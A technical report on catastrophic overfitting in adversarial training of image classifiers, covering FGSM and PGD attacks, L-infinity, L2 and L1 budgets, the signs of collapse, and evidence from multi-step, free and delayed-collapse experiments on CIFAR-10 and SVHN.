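# Catastrophic overfitting outside single-step L-infinity image training

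## What catastrophic overfitting is and how it is recognized

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, in which a machine-learning model is trained on inputs that an attack has altered to make it err. Partway through training, often within a single pass over the data, the model loses its resistance to strong attacks but still resists the weaker attack used to generate its training examples. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the failure, which this report also calls "collapse", in *Fast is Better than Free*, where they trained image classifiers with a single-step attack. Most later research has used the same setting. It is less settled whether collapse also happens with stronger training attacks, with other limits on what an attacker may change, and in models that do not classify images.

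### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from an ordinary one but that a model gets wrong. In an image, the difference may be too small for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported a network that misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

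To find such inputs, an attacker uses the model's loss, the number that measures how wrong an answer is, and looks for the small change that raises it most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this search inside the training objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, ℓ the loss and E the average over the data. The perturbation is δ, and Δ is the budget, the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximization searches the budget for the perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

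A budget usually contains every perturbation whose size, measured in some norm, is at most a radius ε. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L-infinity budget allows every pixel value to change by up to ε. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the coordinates that change. The most studied budget for images is L-infinity with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values of each colour channel.

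Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The one that requires the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K) takes K smaller steps, recomputes the gradient before each, and moves any perturbation that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed point. It often starts from a random point in the budget, and a thorough evaluation repeats it from several.

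Weak attacks, which take few steps, are appealing for training because each extra step requires another pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Wong and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to train a classifier with a one-step attack and about 69 minutes with PGD-7, a seven-step attack.

The attack used to generate training examples (the training attack) can differ from the one used to measure robustness (the evaluation attack). Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named evaluation attack. It can only overstate true robustness, since an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. The worst overstatements come from gradient masking, where the gradients of the loss misdirect attacks so that they miss existing adversarial examples. To guard against this, Croce and Hein (2020)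 combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It contains two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest perturbation able to change the model's prediction, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, and the settings stay the same across datasets, models and norms.

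### The steepest step in each norm

The sign in FGSM comes from the shape of the L-infinity budget. Suppose the loss is linear inside the budget, with gradient g at the input x. A perturbation δ then raises the loss by the inner product of g and δ, and the best step maximizes this product within the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes FGSM as the exact solution of this linear problem. Changing the norm in the same problem gives the steps for L2 and L1. For an input with four coordinates and the gradient (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1), these steps are as follows.

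| Budget | Steepest step | Step for this gradient | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε times the sign of each coordinate of g | ε × (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1.8 ε |
| L2 | ε times g, divided by the Euclidean length of g | ε × (0.84, −0.46, 0.28, 0.09) | 1.08 ε |
| L1 | all of ε on the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient | ε × (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 ε |

Under L-infinity each coordinate has its own limit, so all four move equally far, even the last, whose gradient is a ninth of the first's. Under L2 the coordinates share one limit and move in proportion to their gradients. (Kurakin and colleagues called this step the Fast Gradient L2 method, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).) Under L1 the total movement is fixed, and only the first coordinate moves because each unit of movement has the most effect where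 the gradient is largest.

L0 does not fit into the table because an L0 budget limits how many coordinates change but not how far each one moves. Only the valid range of the input, usually 0 to 1 for a pixel value, limits the movement. The gain from changing a coordinate therefore depends on how far it can move as well as on its slope. Suppose the attacker may change one coordinate of the input (0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with the same gradient as before. The first coordinate has the steepest slope but can rise by only 0.05, for a predicted gain of 0.045. Lowering the second to zero has a predicted gain of 0.25. An L0 attack must therefore choose locations as well as values. If the loss were linear, the attack could simply pick the coordinates with the largest gains. But a linear estimate is unreliable for moves across the whole range of a pixel, and testing every combination is impractical because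 there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

### The original collapse

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, and it ended with 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% against PGD. When they used a quick PGD check to detect the drop and stop training early, the classifier kept 38.86% accuracy against PGD, so FGSM training had produced robustness and later lost it. Starting the FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation budget, with a slightly larger step, avoided the failure and gave 46.06%. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this method also ends at 0% once ε reaches 10/255.

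Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked catastrophic overfitting epoch by epoch (an epoch is one pass over the training data). They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the two attacks had been nearly interchangeable, and their average losses had never differed by more than a factor of 1.05.

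A third quantity, gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. It is the average cosine between the input gradients at x and at a random point within the budget around x. It equals one if the loss is linear inside the budget and is close to zero if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

The Taylor expansion of the loss shows why this matters for a one-step attack:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

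H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. FGSM maximizes the term gᵀδ and ignores the rest. When the curvature is small, the ignored term hardly matters, and a single step finds nearly the worst perturbation in the budget. When the curvature is large, the slope at x poorly predicts the loss a full step away, and the step may produce a harmless perturbation. PGD works better in this case because it recomputes the slope after each short step.

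The neglected term grows with the square of the perturbation's length, and FGSM perturbations are long. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether length was the problem by shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 without a random start. With early stopping, robust accuracy rose from 36.35% to 45.35%, nearly the same as the 45.60% they got with a random start. The collapse does not require a deep network, since it also occurred at ε = 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One of those filters had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero brought the gradient alignment from 0.08 back up to 0.71.

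Further training does not repair the damage, because the training attack no longer produces useful examples. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy along the FGSM direction after a collapse and found it lowest at about a fifth of the full step. The full step goes past this low-accuracy region to points that the network classifies correctly, so the training loss is low there and does not correct the network's errors at smaller steps. Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse.

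### Four marks

FGSM and PGD are only the best-known pair of attacks. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define collapse for any training attack A and any stronger attack B: accuracy under A suddenly rises and accuracy under B suddenly falls, on training and test data alike. In their terms, the model overfits to the weaker attack and not to its training images. Nothing in this definition depends on the L-infinity norm or on a single step. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, likewise describes collapse as more prevalent in single-step training, which leaves room for it elsewhere. The full pattern has four marks:

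1. The model was robust before.
2. Accuracy against the training attack stays high or rises.
3. Accuracy against a stronger attack in the same budget falls to near zero.
4. The change is abrupt.

The reliability of the third mark depends on the evaluation attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded an FGSM run in which PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. PGD-3 accuracy rose to 86% during the same collapse, so a three-step test would have shown an improvement.

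Pan also turns these signs into a numerical test for training logs. A collapse has happened if PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. These thresholds suit CIFAR-10, where a robust model's PGD-10 accuracy is high enough to fall by 30 points, but they would need adjusting for harder tasks.

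In Pan's run, with the weights saved every 25 batches, the collapse took about 75 batches. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a much slower case, from training with one step of DeepFool. This attack approximates the classifier as linear, estimates how far the input is from the nearest decision boundary, and moves it just far enough to cross, so the length of the perturbation varies between images. At ε = 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero only around epoch 65, while accuracy under the training attack rose. At ε = 6/255 there was no collapse. Unlike FGSM perturbations, the DeepFool perturbations became shorter until they were harmless, and longer ones along the same direction remained more effective than short ones. This case clearly shows the first three marks, but a decline over some thirty epochs is hard to call abrupt, which is the fourth. Pan's test would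 very probably reject it, though Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli count it as collapse. It seems more sensible to include such cases and report how long they took than to exclude them with a threshold on speed.

### Robust overfitting and models that were never robust

Robust overfitting has a confusingly similar name. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD at ε = 8/255. Robust test error was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. It then rose gradually to 51.4% over the rest of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. This is ordinary overfitting, a growing gap between performance on training data and test data, and it happens with strong training attacks.

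The size of the drop in robust accuracy does not reliably distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, robust overfitting under an L2 budget raised robust test error from 63.0% to 94.8%, leaving about 5% robust accuracy. A better check is to run the strong attack on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting the model fails there too, as Wong and colleagues observed when they named the phenomenon, whereas in robust overfitting the model does best on the training images. The remedies also differ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for misaligned gradients to FGSM training and saw no catastrophic overfitting in runs of up to 200 epochs, but training beyond 30 epochs still slightly reduced test robustness.

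A model may also end with no robustness because it never had any. An ordinary classifier, trained on unaltered images, has almost no accuracy against PGD at ε = 8/255 throughout training. An adversarial training run that never produced robustness can end with the same score. Final accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish these cases from collapse. Readers also need the training curve, or at least a result from an earlier checkpoint, such as Wong and colleagues' 38.86%.

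### How often fast methods still collapse

Many methods now aim to match the robustness of PGD training with a fraction of the computation, and most of them are designed to prevent collapse. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared 19 of them with two versions of multi-step PGD training, using the same network and schedule for all methods on a given dataset and three random seeds for each method. Their tables don't show how many runs collapsed, because for every run they kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which usually comes from before any collapse.

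Some failures go unnoticed and show up only as variation between seeds. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averages 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two seeds near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. By the same arithmetic, the failed seed would still have scored about 37% under PGD-50, so even fifty steps of PGD can miss most of the damage. FGSM with a random start also varies widely, averaging 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33. However, a small standard deviation does not rule out collapse. Plain FGSM training has a standard deviation of only 0.30, and Pan saw it collapse with all three seeds under the same protocol.

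The training curves are more informative. Pan found 11 collapsed runs among the benchmark's released CIFAR-10 curves. If those curves cover every run in the tables, about one in five of the 57 runs with fast methods collapsed. For CIFAR-100, Pan found nine collapsed runs. That number may well be too low, because the best method there reaches only about 33% accuracy under PGD-10, so few runs could lose the 30 points that Pan's test requires.

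Newer methods can also collapse. Without its safeguard, Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The collapsed runs ended with over 92% accuracy on unaltered images and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. The safeguard resets the weights to their running average whenever held-out PGD-10 accuracy drops more than eight points below its best value. With it, none of four runs collapsed, though Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

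## Training with several attack steps

FGSM training fails when its single long step skips over smaller perturbations where the loss is high, so an obvious remedy is to take several shorter steps. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, two steps are generally enough to prevent collapse. At larger radii, two-step training can still collapse, and so can "free" adversarial training, which reuses gradients to save computation. For seven or ten steps, the only evidence of collapse under an L-infinity budget is one ambiguous result.

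### Step count, step size and radius

An invented one-dimensional example shows how an attack can take several steps and still miss the worst perturbation. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the input, 2.0 at a distance of 0.25ε, 0.05 at 0.4ε and 0.15 at ε, and changes linearly between these points. Each step of the attack moves a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss, and the attack cannot go beyond ε.

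| Attack | Positions | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 1 | 0, 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 steps of 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 steps of 1/3 | 0, 0.33, 0, 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 10 steps of 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, ending at 0.2 | 1.62 |
| 10 steps of 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, then no further movement | 0.15 |

The first step of the two-step attack lands at 0.5, beyond the peak. The loss is rising slightly again there, so the second step continues to the edge. Ten steps of 0.1 climb the near side of the peak and then go back and forth across the top. But ten steps of 0.5 do no better than one, because an attack can miss a peak narrower than its step size however many steps it takes. Training on one-step or two-step examples would therefore do little to remove this peak.

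Steps can also be too short. K steps of size α move the input by at most Kα, so an attack that starts at the input needs Kα to be at least ε to reach the edge of the budget, and one that starts at a random point may need twice as much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the effect for two-step training at ε = 8/255. With a random start, steps of ε/2 gave 45.06% robust accuracy and steps of ε gave 48.07%. Without a random start, steps of ε/2 gave 48.43%. The poor choice of step size lowered robust accuracy by about three points but did not make it collapse.

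Researchers usually set the step size as a fraction of the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used ε/2 for PGD-2 and ε/5 for PGD-10. If the number of steps is fixed, a larger radius means longer steps. At ε = 16/255, PGD-2 changes each pixel value by 8/255 per step, the same amount as FGSM at ε = 8/255, where FGSM training collapses.

### Free training and PGD-2 at larger radii

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves computation by using both the weight gradient and the input gradient from each backward pass. PGD training uses only the input gradient while it builds the perturbation, and then needs another pass to update the weights. Free training repeats each batch of images several times. On every repeat, it updates the weights and moves the perturbation by ε along the sign of the input gradient, clipping the result to the budget. The next repeat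 starts from that perturbation, as Xie, Wang and colleagues explain in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021).

Each image receives several attack steps, but every step is a full ε long, and the weights change between steps. A pixel value stays at the edge of the budget if its gradient keeps the same sign, and returns to where it started if the sign flips.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods at every whole-number radius from 1/255 to 16/255, using five random seeds. Free training repeated each batch eight times and ran for 96 epochs, while the other methods ran for 30. They evaluated the networks using PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. All the methods performed about equally well at radii up to 6/255. The table gives the means and standard deviations of the results at two larger radii, without early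 stopping. "Alignment penalty" refers to their penalty for misaligned gradients.

| Training method | Step size | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Clean accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 73.76 ± 7.4% |
| Free training | ε | 45.90 ± 0.98% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 48.10 ± 9.83% |
| PGD-2 | ε/2 | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 68.65 ± 5.83% |
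| PGD-2 with alignment penalty | ε/2 | 47.76 ± 0.77% | 29.80 ± 0.42% | 61.38 ± 0.71% |
| PGD-10 | ε/5 | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 33.24 ± 0.52% | 60.28 ± 0.50% |

At 16/255, free training ended with no robustness, although PGD-10 training reached 33%. The models had been robust earlier in training, since free training with early stopping did about as well at large radii as the FGSM methods, and FGSM with a random start kept 22.24% at this radius. The first and third marks of collapse are therefore present. The other two are unconfirmed because the published results do not include a training curve or accuracy under free training's own attack.

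For PGD-2 at 16/255, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the average robust accuracy of 9.92% describes individual runs poorly. At least one run must have kept more than 25% while others ended close to zero. The alignment penalty raised the average to 29.80% and almost removed the variation between seeds. At 8/255, where PGD-2 was already stable, the penalty did not improve accuracy. This is strong evidence that PGD-2 fails in the same way as FGSM, because penalizing misaligned gradients should not help if the only problem is that the task is hard.

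Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) also mention in *ZeroGrad* that PGD-2 training at 16/255 "sometimes" gives poor robustness. They may not have observed this independently, since their PGD-2 results at 8/255 match Andriushchenko and Flammarion's to the last digit, including the standard deviations. They propose a different remedy, ZeroGrad, which does not perturb the pixel values with the smallest gradients because the signs of those gradients could easily change. Adding it to PGD-2 gave about 28% robust accuracy at 16/255.

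Low scores on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, are not always due to catastrophic overfitting. PGD-2 reached 47.28% at 8/255, but at 12/255 it averaged 14.30% with a standard deviation of 13.34. The alignment penalty helped, as on CIFAR-10, and raised this average to 31.26%. Free training at 12/255 scored 18.50% in all five runs, with and without an attack. These models had become constant classifiers, which give the same answer for every image, and 18.50% is the share of the most common digit. An attack cannot change a constant answer, so this failure is not catastrophic overfitting. At 8/255, free training averaged 75.34% on unaltered images and 43.16% under attack, with standard deviations of 28.4 and 12.3. One constant classifier and four normal models, each scoring about 90% on unaltered images and 49% under attack, would produce these figures.

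The failures of FGSM and PGD-2 fit the rule that training fails when a single step is longer than the largest radius at which FGSM training works on that dataset. That radius is about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 4/255 on SVHN. PGD-2 was stable on both datasets with steps of 4/255, but it failed on CIFAR-10 with steps of 8/255 and on SVHN with steps of 6/255. If the rule held generally, PGD-10 with steps of ε/5 would be safe on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of about 30/255. However, only four PGD-2 results support the rule, and free training is an exception, since it avoids catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 with steps of 8/255.

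Two-step training may also collapse at the usual radius under some conditions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that Qin and colleagues had earlier seen catastrophic overfitting with PGD-2, apparently at 8/255. They suggest two reasons why their own results differed. Their 30-epoch schedule, which ends with a very low learning rate, may work like early stopping, and Qin and colleagues computed the attack steps with Adam instead of the gradient's sign.

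Longer runs make the schedule a less likely explanation. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 for 200 epochs, using sign-based steps. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.61% for PGD-2 training, 37.89% for PGD-7 and 0.01% for FGSM. In 60-epoch runs with a different learning-rate schedule, PGD-2 had reached 41.87% and PGD-7 46.88%. Both methods scored eight to nine points lower in the long runs, and the similar size of the drops suggests robust overfitting.

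### Delayed collapse

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), who introduced ELLE in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, describe two forms of delayed catastrophic overfitting. In the first, a method avoids collapse at one radius but not at some larger radius, with the same training schedule. In the second, it avoids collapse when trained for a given number of epochs but not in a longer run at the same radius.

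Their clearest example of both forms is N-FGSM, a single-step method that starts from stronger random noise, up to 2ε per pixel value, and does not clip the result to the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, N-FGSM did not collapse in 30-epoch runs at any radius up to 26/255, but in 200-epoch runs it collapsed at 18/255 and above. In 1,000-epoch runs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255, its robust accuracy repeatedly vanished and returned within a few epochs, so measuring it only at the end could have missed the collapses.

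The length of a run may matter less than its learning rate. At 18/255, N-FGSM did not collapse in the short run but collapsed at around epoch 30 of the 200-epoch run, which is no later than the end of the short run. By then the short schedule had lowered the learning rate almost to zero, whereas the long one held it at 0.1 until epoch 100. On another 200-epoch schedule, N-FGSM collapsed at about epoch 150. The longer runs in these experiments also train at a high learning rate for longer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of length from that of learning rate.

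Xie and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 over 200 epochs, averaging the results of three runs. FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 30, and adding a random start only delayed the collapse to around epoch 180. The multi-step method, PGD-7, remained stable to the end. The researchers also tracked the distance between the network's outputs for the FGSM and PGD versions of the same images. This distance rose sharply at each collapse and hardly changed under PGD-7 training.

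Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained PGD-10 models only on the short schedules, so their experiments test whether PGD-10 collapses at larger radii but not whether it collapses in longer runs. They covered 32 combinations of dataset and radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with three seeds for their main comparison. In 31 of these combinations, the standard deviation of PGD-10's accuracy under AutoAttack is at most 0.73 points. If one run had collapsed and the other two had not, the standard deviation would be larger, except where accuracy is already very low.

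The exception is CIFAR-10 at 20/255:

| Radius | PGD-10 training, accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| 16/255 | 24.77 ± 0.26% |
| 18/255 | 21.30 ± 0.12% |
| 20/255 | 13.55 ± 7.11% |
| 22/255 | 16.26 ± 0.73% |
| 24/255 | 15.44 ± 0.00% |
| 26/255 | 14.42 ± 0.00% |

At least one of the three runs at 20/255 must have scored below 10% to produce this mean and standard deviation. The figures would fit two runs near 18.6%, which is about what the neighbouring radii would suggest, and one near 3.5%. The low run could not have been a constant classifier, which would score 10%. It may have collapsed, but the paper's text does not discuss the result, and only a training curve could show whether the run was more robust earlier. The stable results at 22/255 and above also count against a simple threshold at 20/255, although the zero standard deviations at the two largest radii suggest that each of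 those figures comes from a single run.

How much such radii matter is also debatable. Golgooni and colleagues consider 16/255 doubtful for CIFAR-10 because perturbations of that size can change what an image really shows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues looked at nine attacked images from each of three datasets, with perturbations of up to 26/255 for the CIFAR images. The changes were visible, but the group judged that they did not clearly alter what a person would see in the images. Both groups were looking for the limits of a training method, and an unrealistic radius can still be informative for that purpose.

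### Why more steps help

At 8/255, PGD-10 training stays stable even when every perturbation is moved to a corner of the budget, where each pixel value changes by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this to see whether PGD is stable because its perturbations are more varied than those of FGSM, which trains only on corners, whereas PGD can also stop inside the budget. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps FGSM for the same reason. Pushing each PGD-10 perturbation to the nearest corner during training gave 50.64 ± 0.23% robust accuracy over five seeds, against 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary PGD-10. Plain FGSM ended at zero.

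Shortening the FGSM step helps, but perturbation length alone does not explain the collapse, because corner-projected perturbations are as long as FGSM's and cause none. The attacks differ in how they choose a corner. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, while PGD-10 updates its choice nine times. A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, which leaves plenty of room for a better choice. The one-dimensional example has only one corner on the side of the peak, and projecting the ten-step result onto it would bring the loss back down to 0.15. Corner-projected training would therefore miss such a peak, so its success suggests that these networks did not develop peaks of this kind.

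*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that does not depend on an attack finding the peak. The paper uses interval bound propagation, which computes upper and lower limits for every value in the network, layer by layer. The final limits give a loss that no perturbation in the budget can exceed, so this bound covers peaks of any width. On CIFAR-10, the bound was lower for networks trained with more attack steps. As the radius grew, it rose for N-FGSM but fell for PGD-5 and PGD-10. The N-FGSM results varied widely between runs because some collapsed. The bound can be far above the true worst case, so the opposite trends are more informative than the values.

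More recent work also finds that single-step training is the vulnerable case. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which reacts to a hidden trigger pattern in its input. It reports that FGSM training tends to produce this trigger-like behaviour and PGD training does not, and attributes the difference to the wider variety of directions in PGD perturbations. This is compatible with the corner test, because perturbations can point in many directions and still all end at corners. Other explanations attribute collapse to a drift of the weights (Pan) or to the mixed second derivatives of the loss with respect to weights and inputs.

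The stability of PGD-10 does not carry over to every budget, since training can collapse with ten steps under an L1 budget and with twenty under an L0 budget. Even under L-infinity, most of the evidence that training with seven or ten steps is stable comes from runs at 8/255 or short runs at larger radii. None of these experiments includes a long PGD-7 or PGD-10 run at a large radius, the setting most likely to reveal a delayed collapse.

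### Changing the number of steps during training

If a network needs several steps only when its loss surface becomes irregular, training could use one or two steps most of the time and add more when necessary. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, developed a method that does this with a measurement from the attack itself. In place of PGD they use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which updates the perturbation δ as follows:

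δ ← (1 − γ) δ + γ ε sign(g)

Here g is the gradient at the current point and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. For the first step γ is 1, so the attack begins with the FGSM perturbation. Each later step takes a weighted average of the current perturbation and a new corner. The final perturbation is therefore a weighted average of the corners from all steps. If the gradient signs never change, these corners are identical and the average has the greatest possible L2 length, ε√d for an input with d values; otherwise the corners partly cancel and the average is shorter.

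Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call the length divided by ε√d the distortion. For two equally weighted steps, it equals √(1 − p), where p is the share of pixel values whose gradient changes sign. This share is 19% at a distortion of 0.9 and about half at 0.71.

They tracked distortion during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It was high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and fell sharply when robustness collapsed at around epoch 23. Distortion measured with a two-step attack also fell, although that attack fooled the network only 16% of the time. The shape of an attack's path can therefore reveal a loss of robustness even when the attack is too weak to reveal it through accuracy. Gradient alignment gave a slightly clearer signal than distortion in their comparison.

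The adaptive method measures average distortion on the first few batches of each epoch. For the rest of the epoch, the attack uses two more steps if the average is below a chosen threshold and half as many if it is above. Over five runs, thresholds of about 0.9 at 8/255 and 0.88 at 16/255 gave the best balance between training time and robustness. With these thresholds, training began with few steps and gradually added more. Distortion also declined slowly in many-step runs that did not collapse, which suggests that networks need stronger attacks later in training even without a collapse.

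A theorem in the same paper shows why high distortion can justify using fewer steps. If the distortion after K steps is at least √(1 − η), the final perturbation differs from the FGSM perturbation by at most √((K − 1)η), again as a fraction of ε√d. For two steps and a distortion of 0.95, the difference is at most 0.31, so the second step has changed little. For ten steps, the bound is much weaker, at 0.94. High distortion also does not rule out a missed peak in the loss. In the one-dimensional example, a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack would jump to the edge and stay there because the loss is still rising at that point, so distortion would be at its maximum even though the attack had missed the peak.

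Wang and colleagues vary the attack on a fixed schedule, without monitoring the network. They train for one epoch on blends of unaltered images, one on single-step adversarial examples and one on multi-step examples, then repeat the cycle. A variant increases the number of attack steps during training, for example from two to five to eight. The table gives their results for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

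| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01% | 412 minutes |
| Three-epoch cycle, 2 steps | 32.57% | 410 minutes |
| PGD-2 | 33.61% | 596 minutes |
| Three-epoch cycle, 2 to 5 to 8 steps | 36.19% | 619 minutes |
| PGD-7 | 37.89% | 1,565 minutes |

Using two-step examples in only one epoch out of three was enough to avoid collapse, with the same amount of computation as FGSM training. The two-step examples may not be the only reason, because the cycle also uses unattacked images in another third of the epochs and never has two single-step epochs in a row.

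Xie and colleagues needed even fewer multi-step examples. They trained with FGSM but also attacked one image in each batch with PGD-3, and penalized the network for giving different outputs for the FGSM and PGD versions of that image. The network kept about 46% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack and did not collapse. On CIFAR-10, both groups tested only at 8/255, where PGD-2 training is stable. At 16/255, where training on two-step examples throughout can fail, an occasional two-step or three-step example may not be enough.

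## L2 budgets and the norms between L2 and L-infinity

At the radii researchers normally use, single-step training is much less prone to collapse under an L2 budget than under an L-infinity budget. But the usual L2 radii allow much smaller perturbations, and L2 training can also collapse once the perturbations are of similar size. The Lp norms vary continuously from L2 to L-infinity, so researchers can change p and see where collapse begins.

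### L2 training at ordinary and large radii

Rice and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for 200 epochs with a one-step L2 attack of radius 128/255. Robust accuracy peaked at 70.8% and ended at 68.4%. Training with a ten-step attack gave almost the same result, peaking at 71.6% and ending at 68.9%, so the one-step model showed only ordinary robust overfitting. Under L-infinity at 8/255, one-step training with a random start and the recommended step of 10/255 collapsed, and they had to shorten the step to 7/255.

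*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) starts from a similar contrast. A CIFAR-10 network collapsed under one-step L-infinity training at 8/255 but remained stable under L2 training at 32/255. The L2 radius allows a far smaller perturbation, even though the number is larger. At these radii, an FGSM step on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 55ε, or 1.74, while the one-step L2 perturbation has length ε, or 0.13. For the same curvature, the part of the loss that a one-step attack ignores would be about 190 times larger in the L-infinity case, so size alone could explain the contrast. *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, a shorter version of this work by Mehouachi and Jabari, limits the observation to small perturbations.

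A fairer comparison needs larger L2 radii. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, report that one-step L2 training on CIFAR-10 collapses at a radius of around 2 but not at 1.5. They also added a faint, class-specific pattern to every image that made its class easy to recognize. Training on these images collapsed at a radius of 1.5 when the pattern's strength was close to the radius, but did not collapse at a radius of 1. The table lists these results with the L2 results above and the L-infinity results of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in order of perturbation length.

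| One-step training on CIFAR-10 | L2 length of the step | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| L2, radius 32/255 | 0.13 | No |
| L2, radius 128/255 | 0.50 | No |
| L2, radius 1, with added patterns | 1.00 | No |
| L-infinity, radius 6/255 | 1.30 | No |
| L2, radius 1.5 | 1.50 | No |
| L2, radius 1.5, with added patterns | 1.50 | Yes |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 1.74 | Yes |
| L2, radius about 2 | 2.00 | Yes |

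On unmodified images, L-infinity training starts to collapse at step lengths between 1.30 and 1.74, and L2 training between 1.5 and about 2. Because these ranges overlap, L2 training may have no advantage, and at most it tolerates steps about one and a half times as long. The comparison is reasonably well matched, since both groups used an 18-layer residual network and a 30-epoch schedule. The L2 threshold is its weakest part, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues state it in a figure caption and did not set out to measure it.

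An L2 budget is harder to train against than an L-infinity budget with the same maximum L2 length. An L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, along with many perturbations that change a few pixels a great deal. Length also cannot be the only cause, because the added patterns changed the outcome at a fixed radius of 1.5.

### The one-step Lp perturbation

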